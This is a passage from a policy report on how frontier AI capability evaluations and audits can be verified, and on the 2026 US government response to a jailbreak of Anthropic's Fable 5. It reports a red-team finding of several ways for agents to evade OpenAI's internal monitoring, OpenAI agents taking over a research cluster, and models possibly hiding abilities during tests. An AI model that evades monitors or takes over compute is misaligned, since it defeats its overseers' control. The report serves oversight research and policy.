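| **Elicitation** | Exact model version; active safeguards; techniques used | Refusals made the model look incapable |
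| **Model's performance** | Average or best score; number of runs; uncertainty; results in other conditions | The company reported a lucky run |
| **Baseline** | Who the human participants were and how they did, or another comparison | The "experts" were not very expert |
| **Interpretation** | Conclusions; what would disprove them; time to study results before release; disagreements | Staff objected or had no time to object |

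Under STREAM, a report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting it partly, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to assemble it from several papers. The criteria are specific because companies could easily meet vague ones with vague answers. For example, the report has to say whether the company chose its threshold before or after it saw the results, because a company that chose it afterwards could have put it just above the model's score.

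Companies don't lose points for leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon, as long as they give those details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement about the details in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Tom Reed and two co-authors, applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample questions and elicitation conditions. The companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues found the same of the safety frameworks.

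STREAM's main limitation is that it scores the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. A company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad evaluation, although experts could then see that it was bad. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Uplift trials and hacking tests, which are now the tests most likely to determine release decisions, need some different criteria.

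### Enough access to repeat the test

An outsider who doubts a result must be able to rerun the test. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels of access, which they think correspond to three standards in the Code.

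| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Questions and answers; written reasoning; versions without safety training or filters | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each word | Also full view of the model's internal workings |
| **Information** | Outline of training data and safeguards; company's assertions about its own tests | Also detailed methods of the company's tests | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of training data |
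| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Standard in the Code** | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The first level is enough to repeat most published tests and find obvious problems. The second makes it easier to measure rare behaviour. If an evaluator can see that a model gives a dangerous short answer a probability of 0.2%, the evaluator can learn from one query what might otherwise take about 500. This works less well for a long hacking task because it involves thousands of successive choices. Further training can bring out abilities that instructions alone do not. At the third level, evaluators can look inside the model for signs that it is holding back. Researchers have found this useful on open-weight models, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed one.

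Companies have often given evaluators much less time than the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or find out whether the model or the testers caused a failure. Companies can also share too little information. For one evaluation, METR had to rely on OpenAI's statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

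Companies have some good reasons for caution. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a version without safeguards would be valuable to criminals. Four weeks of testing can also delay a release, and the model may change too much in that time for the results to still apply. Charnock and colleagues think the second level is feasible now with existing precautions, because evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model on the company's servers, with accounts that expire and a log of everything they do. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so companies may already allow more access than they say, or have security problems that outsiders cannot see.

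### Keeping the tasks secret

Repeating a test is of little use if the model has memorised the answers. Anything published online may end up in the training data of later models, and a developer can also train on imitations of a known test without copying any questions. ISED therefore recommends withholding part of every test set, and probably a large part. The withheld questions also help to detect the problem, because a model that scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on withheld ones of the same difficulty has probably seen the public ones.

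NIST began a testing programme on this principle in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, and NIST runs them on data it keeps private. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, and none tests for a dangerous capability.

Keeping test questions secret makes a test harder to check, because outsiders cannot see whether the questions are any good. Publishing sample questions helps, as does letting experts review the whole set in confidence. When an evaluator sends secret questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so after one use their secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to look. The evaluator could run the model elsewhere, but then the developer would have to hand over a copy of the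 model, its most valuable asset.

### Proving which model took the test

A company could also test one version of a model and release another, perhaps unintentionally, because developers keep adjusting models until just before release. The simplest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's parameters. The company records the hash when the model is tested, and an auditor compares it with the released model's hash. This takes very little computation. But any change to the parameters, even harmless compression that makes the model cheaper to run, produces a completely different hash, so a rule would have to specify which changes require a new test.

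The fingerprint also covers only the model's parameters. Testers often examine a version without safeguards, but customers use the same model with filters, instructions and tools around it. A complete record would identify each of these separately.

Outsiders can roughly check whether two copies of a model match, without the company's help, by asking both the same questions many times and comparing the patterns in their answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this method on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from the original's. The method requires a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models, and it cannot show whether a difference matters for safety.

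Secure hardware could keep both the evaluator's questions and the developer's model secret. Some AI chips can run software in a protected area, or enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer would load its encrypted model and the evaluator its encrypted questions. The chip would run the test, release only the score, and sign a statement (an attestation) that identifies the model and the test by their digital fingerprints. Anyone could then verify the statement with the chip maker's public key.

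The extra computation is modest. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024. Security is a bigger concern. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from processors with such protected areas, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has to every machine in its own data centre. For an important test, the machine might have to be somewhere that neither side controls. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

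A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer would publish the fingerprint of its model and attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it, which anyone could check without seeing the parameters. But producing the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are many times larger, and one hacking attempt can involve thousands of runs. For now the method suits small models or spot checks on a few answers.

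Neither technique can prove that a test was worth running. An attestation would be just as valid for a weak test with poor elicitation, and it wouldn't reveal how many worse results the company had discarded unless the system recorded every run. For the next few years, evaluators who work through a controlled interface and compare fingerprints will probably give more assurance for the money than cryptographic proofs.

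### Which standards exist?

The United States has produced the most detailed drafts. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published draft AI 800-2 on how to choose a test, run it and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that the guidance is voluntary and covers only automated tests. The International Network's best-practice document builds on this guidance and has similar gaps. It largely leaves out uplift trials, attacks on safeguards, the interpretation of results and the extra problems of testing agents, so it omits much of what a regulator would need to judge a dangerous model.

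NIST's draft on uplift trials, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's older projects include guidelines on preventing misuse, which reached a second draft in January 2025, and an outline for a "zero draft" on testing, which NIST hopes will speed up the work of standards organisations.

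ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped releasing its research and has no permanent leader, and that the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House said in August it had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but did not disclose the document or the metrics. Companies may learn a lot from such tests, but outsiders cannot check them.

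The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works more slowly and on broader questions. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can be certified as complying with it, but certification doesn't show what a particular model can do. ISO's series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, is more relevant to capability evaluation, though it covers AI systems in general and sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

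In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, and even those standards are late. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute until there is a European standard. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, to measure what they are supposed to measure, and to produce results that apply outside the test. These are the right requirements, but the Code doesn't specify how many attempts are enough, how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, or what result should count as dangerous.

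## Who should do the checking, and who should pay for it?

Outside checkers need access to a company's secrets and enough independence to report bad news about it. It is hard to have both, because the company usually controls the access and often pays for the checking. Governments can do the testing themselves, let each developer hire an auditor, or license private verifiers and assign them to companies.

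| | Government testers | Auditors chosen by the developer | Verifiers licensed and assigned by government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Britain's AI Security Institute; America's CAISI | Illinois's audits from 2028 | Proposals only, for frontier AI |
| **Access** | By agreement with the developer; may use classified knowledge | By contract, or by law where an audit is compulsory | By law |
| **Staff** | Public employees, paid less than in industry | Small specialist groups; perhaps large accounting firms later | The same pool of people |
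| **Powers** | Can advise, but not compel access or action | Can report what they find | Can report to a regulator that imposes the consequences |
| **Main conflict of interest** | The government may want its AI industry to win | The auditor wants the client to hire it again | The verifier wants to keep its licence and may lobby those who grant it |

### Government testers

The AI Security Institute is the strongest example of the first arrangement. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it had tested over 30 frontier models. Its top technical salaries were around £145,000, far less than leading developers pay, so it relies partly on people motivated by public service.

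The American centre, CAISI, is much smaller. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year. It has also tested open-weight models from China's DeepSeek, which it could do without anyone's permission.

Governments can test for some dangers that private auditors cannot. The details of nuclear weapon design are classified, so a private auditor could not lawfully write a full set of questions about them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models for this knowledge. A government institute also does not depend on the developer for repeat business.

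But it does need the developer's cooperation, since neither institute can demand a model. That gives it a reason to be tactful about what it publishes. Governments also have their own interests. They want their countries' AI companies to succeed, they buy the companies' products, and their intelligence agencies may prefer to use a new hacking ability quietly rather than announce it. Political support can disappear too, as CAISI's loss of a permanent leader and its halt to publishing research show. Testers can also cause harm, as the AI Security Institute did when its agents attacked real people during a cyber test, so somebody has to check them too.

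### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois has chosen the second arrangement. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

The audit covers compliance with one section of the act, which deals with the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risks and false statements. Some law firms' summaries say it covers the whole act, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly is narrower. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another section. An auditor would probably still look at how the company handles incidents, because the company has to describe this in its framework and follow that framework.

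The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The law does not mention access to the model itself.

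The act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the company chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. The act does not require companies to rotate auditors or auditors to hold a licence, and it does not clearly prevent an auditor from also selling the company advice.

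The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the statute, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted report, and even when they request access, they get it "with redactions". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, also describes a redacted copy, while the law firm Cooley writes that the company gives the two offices "the audit report", without mentioning redactions.

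DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation. Companies must keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward. It would be simpler to let the attorney general read it. At present, even a company that failed an audit decides which passages officials can see, within the law's limits on redaction.

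The larger limitation, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, is that the audits test each company only against its own standards, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. But audits could settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

An honest audit also creates legal risk for the company. Cooley warns that the findings could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. This makes the audit useful to the state but gives the company a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

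### How other laws dropped or softened the duty

California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. According to a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 then required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill that September, and the final law only requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. New York's legislature initially passed a bill similar to Illinois's law, according to NYU Stern, but the amended RAISE Act doesn't require audits.

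A later bill in the California Assembly defined "AI auditor" and "covered audit" and would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. An expert from the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that such a framework was "the first step" towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

The EU's Code of Practice focuses on the model rather than the company's paperwork. Signatories must normally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as another that has already passed a full assessment, or if they look for evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and find none who are qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exception makes sense given the shortage of evaluators,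 but a company could qualify for it by offering low fees or unattractive terms.

### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may go further than any of these. On 24 July 2026, its Senate passed a $575 million borrowing package for economic development that included AI rules (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rules would make Massachusetts the first American state to require independent reviews of the catastrophic risks of leading companies' models at least every 120 days.

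The Massachusetts Senate's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), keeps an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's and adds a separate evaluation of the danger itself. The evaluators would get the company's most capable models and its unredacted documents. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk, consider how far the models could automate AI research, and judge whether the company's own risk report was complete, rigorous and fairly redacted. They would have to report any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. They would also publish the public version of their report themselves, though it could be redacted in the same ways as the company's documents.

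The company would have to update its risk report at least every 180 days and engage evaluators within 30 days of each report. If reports were 180 days apart, it would need an extra evaluation between them to keep to the 120-day limit, for a total of about four a year. Publishing a report every 120 days would reduce that to three.

Evaluators would have to certify their independence to the attorney general and disclose their funding and other recent work for the company. The company would pay them at market rates unless the state arranged another source of money. The attorney general would have to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. If the legislature provided the money, the attorney general would also have to offer government or pooled funding. The office could also rate evaluators on the quality of their work.

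Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that this position put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared Illinois's audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. According to Ryan, OpenAI also fears that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. That objection seems overstated, because under the amendment companies could release models without waiting for an evaluation, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. The reviews would still take up specialists' time.

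The provision may not survive. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its own version of the package by 148 votes to 2 without any frontier AI rules. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and had not agreed by 3 December. The bill expires if they don't finish by 5 January 2027. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reports that the House majority leader does not expect the legislature to complete all 13 outstanding bills.

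### When the auditor works for the company it audits

Other industries have long let companies choose and pay their own examiners. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, but since then borrowers have mostly paid. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks selling bundles of mortgages could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Bad models and an unexpected fall in house prices contributed, so payment does not explain all of the failure. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to the riskiest kinds of product. The final law required only a study, and regulators never created the board.

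Financial audit has a better record, partly because of reforms that followed the Enron scandal. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded with a law that banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, made the lead partner rotate every five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They choose many of the riskier audits, so the figure overstates the general problem, but the public would probably not know about these deficiencies if auditors still inspected one another.

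In financial audit, directors who answer to shareholders choose the auditor, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model have no say in who audits its developer.

The best evidence on how to fix the conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, some polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new arrangement, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper inspection. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second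 year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest only under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not the auditors' character. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts.

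A calculation shows why the parts of the reform work together. Suppose an AI auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years. If a critical report has an even chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor $5 million on average. A false clean report costs nothing unless a re-check exposes it, in which case the auditor loses a licence worth $20 million. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If somebody else assigns the clients and pays a fixed fee, a critical report costs the auditor nothing, and even a small chance of exposure is enough to keep the auditor honest.

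The experiment tested the changes together, so the contribution of each is unknown. It also involved something easy to measure. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and expect a similar reading, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability or whether managers take safety seriously. Random assignment may also give a company an auditor who knows little about biology. The findings therefore apply best to standard tests that a second team can repeat. They apply less certainly to broad judgements about a company, though common funding would help there too.

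Donations are another way to avoid depending on clients. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. But donors can lose interest. Many donors in this field also believe that AI is very dangerous, and companies can cite that belief to dismiss an unwelcome finding. A compulsory fee on all large developers would be a steadier source of funding. Illinois already charges developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and it could have collected the auditors' fees in the same way.

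### How much confidence an audit gives

Two honest audits can differ greatly in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. At Level 2 the auditor needs more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including its security and decision-making. Level 3 goes further in the same direction. At Level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

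Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 soon for the leading companies. They think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So for the next few years, even very good auditors will have to assume that the company is not deceiving them in a sophisticated way.

Illinois's audit doesn't fit neatly on this scale because it covers much of the organisation, as Level 2 does, but doesn't guarantee any testing of the model. Deeper access can reveal a lot. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and discovered that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when they began testing.

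An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review, and software would monitor for smaller changes in between. Under Illinois's annual cycle, a clean report could stay on a company's website while the company releases several new models.

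To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for favourable terms, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could withdraw accreditation.

### From government examiners to licensed verifiers

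ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a national plan that combines public and private checking. The advocacy group separates two questions that Illinois's audit could easily confuse. The first is whether a company follows its safety framework, which a qualified outsider can determine. The second is whether the framework is good enough, which depends on how much danger the public should accept. ARI would let private verifiers help with the first but always leave the second to government.

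In the first phase, government teams would conduct every examination. Some would test models, while others would continuously inspect each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In the second phase, the government and one accredited private verifier, chosen by the developer, would each examine every kind of risk. In the third, two private verifiers would conduct most of the examinations, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Each phase would begin separately for each kind of risk, and only after an official certified that enough accredited verifiers existed. Examinations of a company's hacking risks might therefore be in the third phase while those of its biological risks were still in the first.

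In the third phase, if the developer's chosen verifier finds nothing wrong and the assigned one finds a serious breach, the disagreement would lead to a review, and one of them could lose its accreditation. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself so that it had the skill to repeat a verifier's work. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

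That last rule, the cap on the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer, could be impossible to meet in such a small market. If a verifier worked only for five equally large developers, each would provide 20% of its revenue, which would exceed a 10% cap. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

A bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would have large developers hire verifiers licensed and overseen by the federal government, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test and proposes that CAISI, working with security agencies and outside experts, decide how much risk is acceptable.

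One danger of licensing verifiers is that a developer could defend itself in court by arguing that a licensed verifier had cleared its model. A verifier with legal immunity would also have less reason to be careful. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing. It would give verifiers some protection while government examiners did the same work, and reduce it once the public depended on the verifiers. This approach seems right, although insurers may charge a new verifier a great deal to cover the risk of missing a catastrophe.

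ARI's plan also depends on a capable and fair government. The group complains that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Giving that government a permanent team of examiners would help only if the law also required it to publish its standards, as ARI proposes. Still, it is safer to start with public examiners, because a government that has never run the tests would struggle to recognise a bad private verifier, and there are few of them to choose from.

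### Are there enough qualified people?

Nobody licenses frontier AI auditors yet, so there is no register showing how many exist. METR had a few dozen staff in 2025, and Apollo Research and the other specialist groups were about the same size or smaller. ARI judges that "no healthy IVO market exists today" (IVO stands for independent verification organisation). Large accounting firms could quickly supply people to examine internal controls, but few of their staff could test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen.

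The number of specialists needed may be smaller than this shortage suggests. Suppose six large developers each have three evaluations a year, the minimum Massachusetts would require. Each evaluation covers four subjects, and each subject takes four specialists six weeks. That comes to 1,728 weeks of work, or about 38 people working 45 weeks a year. At $500,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $19 million a year, or a little over $3 million for each developer. Money is therefore not the main obstacle for companies this large.

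Finding 38 people who are both expert and independent is harder. Many of the best candidates have recently worked for a developer or hope to, and a longer waiting period would disqualify more of them. The AI Security Institute, CAISI, the European AI Office and the companies' own safety teams also need the same people. AI can take over some of the routine work, such as reading transcripts, but auditors would then need to check a tool that may come from a company they are auditing.

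Work also arrives unevenly. A testing body that can handle two models at a time, for four weeks each, can test 26 a year. If six developers each submit a model in the same week, the last two wait eight weeks for testing to start and twelve for their results.

A law therefore has to say what happens if the deadline passes before the check is finished. If the company may then release the model, it has a reason to provide access late and answer questions slowly. If it must wait, an underfunded agency can delay a useful model even when the developer has done nothing wrong. Illinois makes no exception for a company that cannot find an auditor, but its fines are so small that a large developer could treat them as a fee for skipping the audit.

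Drug regulation shows how deadlines can affect testers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and the agency has accepted target dates in return. Reviews became much faster. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed their data. If the researchers were right, hurried reviewers approved drugs that needed more scrutiny.

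An AI law could reduce this pressure by starting the testing period only when the testers confirm that they have the model and documents they need. If the testers still ran out of time through their own delays, they could publish what they had and hadn't finished, so that nobody mistook an incomplete test for one that found no problems.

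## What should happen when a model proves dangerous?

A test that finds a danger protects people only if someone acts on the result. Possible responses range from publishing the finding to making the company stop training. Responses that are more burdensome or harder to undo should require stronger evidence. But some models could do great harm within days, so a government may also need to take temporary action on weaker evidence and justify it afterwards.

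### From a warning to a halt

| Consequence | What happens | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | The public learns of the finding | A checked result, without details that help attackers |
| **Warning to defenders** | Those at risk get time to prepare | A credible early sign, even if nobody has confirmed it |
| **Required safeguards** | The developer must add filters, monitoring or identity checks | A test result above an agreed threshold, or tests that cannot rule the danger out |
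| **Limited access** | Only vetted users get the model | Safeguards that fail under attack, on a model that offers much more than existing tools |
| **Release gate** | The model stays unreleased until it meets a stated condition | The developer's proof that the model meets the condition |
| **Recall** | The developer withdraws a model already in use | A demonstrated, serious danger specific to that model |
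| **Halt to training** | Development or internal use stops | Signs that the developer cannot contain the model |
| **Liability** | The developer compensates victims | Proof that the model probably caused the harm and, in a negligence case, that the developer was careless |

A warning can rest on weak evidence because a false alarm does little more than make defenders run some unnecessary checks. A recall needs much stronger evidence because hospitals, banks and other businesses may depend on the model. A release gate also shifts the burden of proof from officials, who must show that a model is dangerous to recall it, to the developer, who must show that its model is safe enough to release and must wait if the evidence is unclear. Drug companies already bear this burden for every new medicine.

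Blocking a model's release does not prevent it from doing harm inside the company, as when OpenAI agents took over one of the company's research clusters. This is the strongest argument for a power to halt training. OpenAI's own two-week pause in August suggests that a short halt is practical.

### Eighteen days in June

In the summer of 2026, the US government used several of these consequences without a law written for any of them. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical one in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them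 to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability.

The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal forum Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created one anyway without statutory authority.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of vetted defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. On 12 June the company received an export-control directive to cut off access for all foreign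 nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same task, and all of them could write the same code, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

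The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

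Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable even harder to use for defending computer systems.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access customer by customer. CAISI, the government's testing body, evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered its questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. OpenAI had said from the start that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

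### Was this licensing?

Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Officials have some reason to act before investigating fully. When they hear that a model's safeguards have failed, they cannot know at once how badly, and a proper inquiry takes weeks. The controls were also temporary, and they led to a stronger filter.

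But the directive was poorly suited to the danger. It barred foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and it locked out Anthropic staff who might have helped fix the problem. Anthropic received only verbal evidence. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that Fable's users see only the model's answers, not its parameters or code, and that the rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The government could reply that access does give away the technology, because rivals can train their own models on the answers, a method called distillation. A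 challenge would have been difficult because the export-control statute exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary court review of government agencies.

Critics with very different politics described the result as licensing without published criteria. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a supporter of AI development complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list of GPT-5.6 partners was secret and that organisations had no way to apply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

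The description is fair, because although OpenAI was formally free to refuse the government's request, it had seen a competitor lose its best product overnight two weeks earlier. An ordinary licence at least comes with published conditions, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

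One difficulty is that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique might score high on ease of use, since it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. A regulator could sensibly require a high score on that criterion before any recall, though it should set the scale itself rather than leave that to the companies.

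### What Congress, the companies and Europe propose

As of early December, three major proposals were pending in Congress. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

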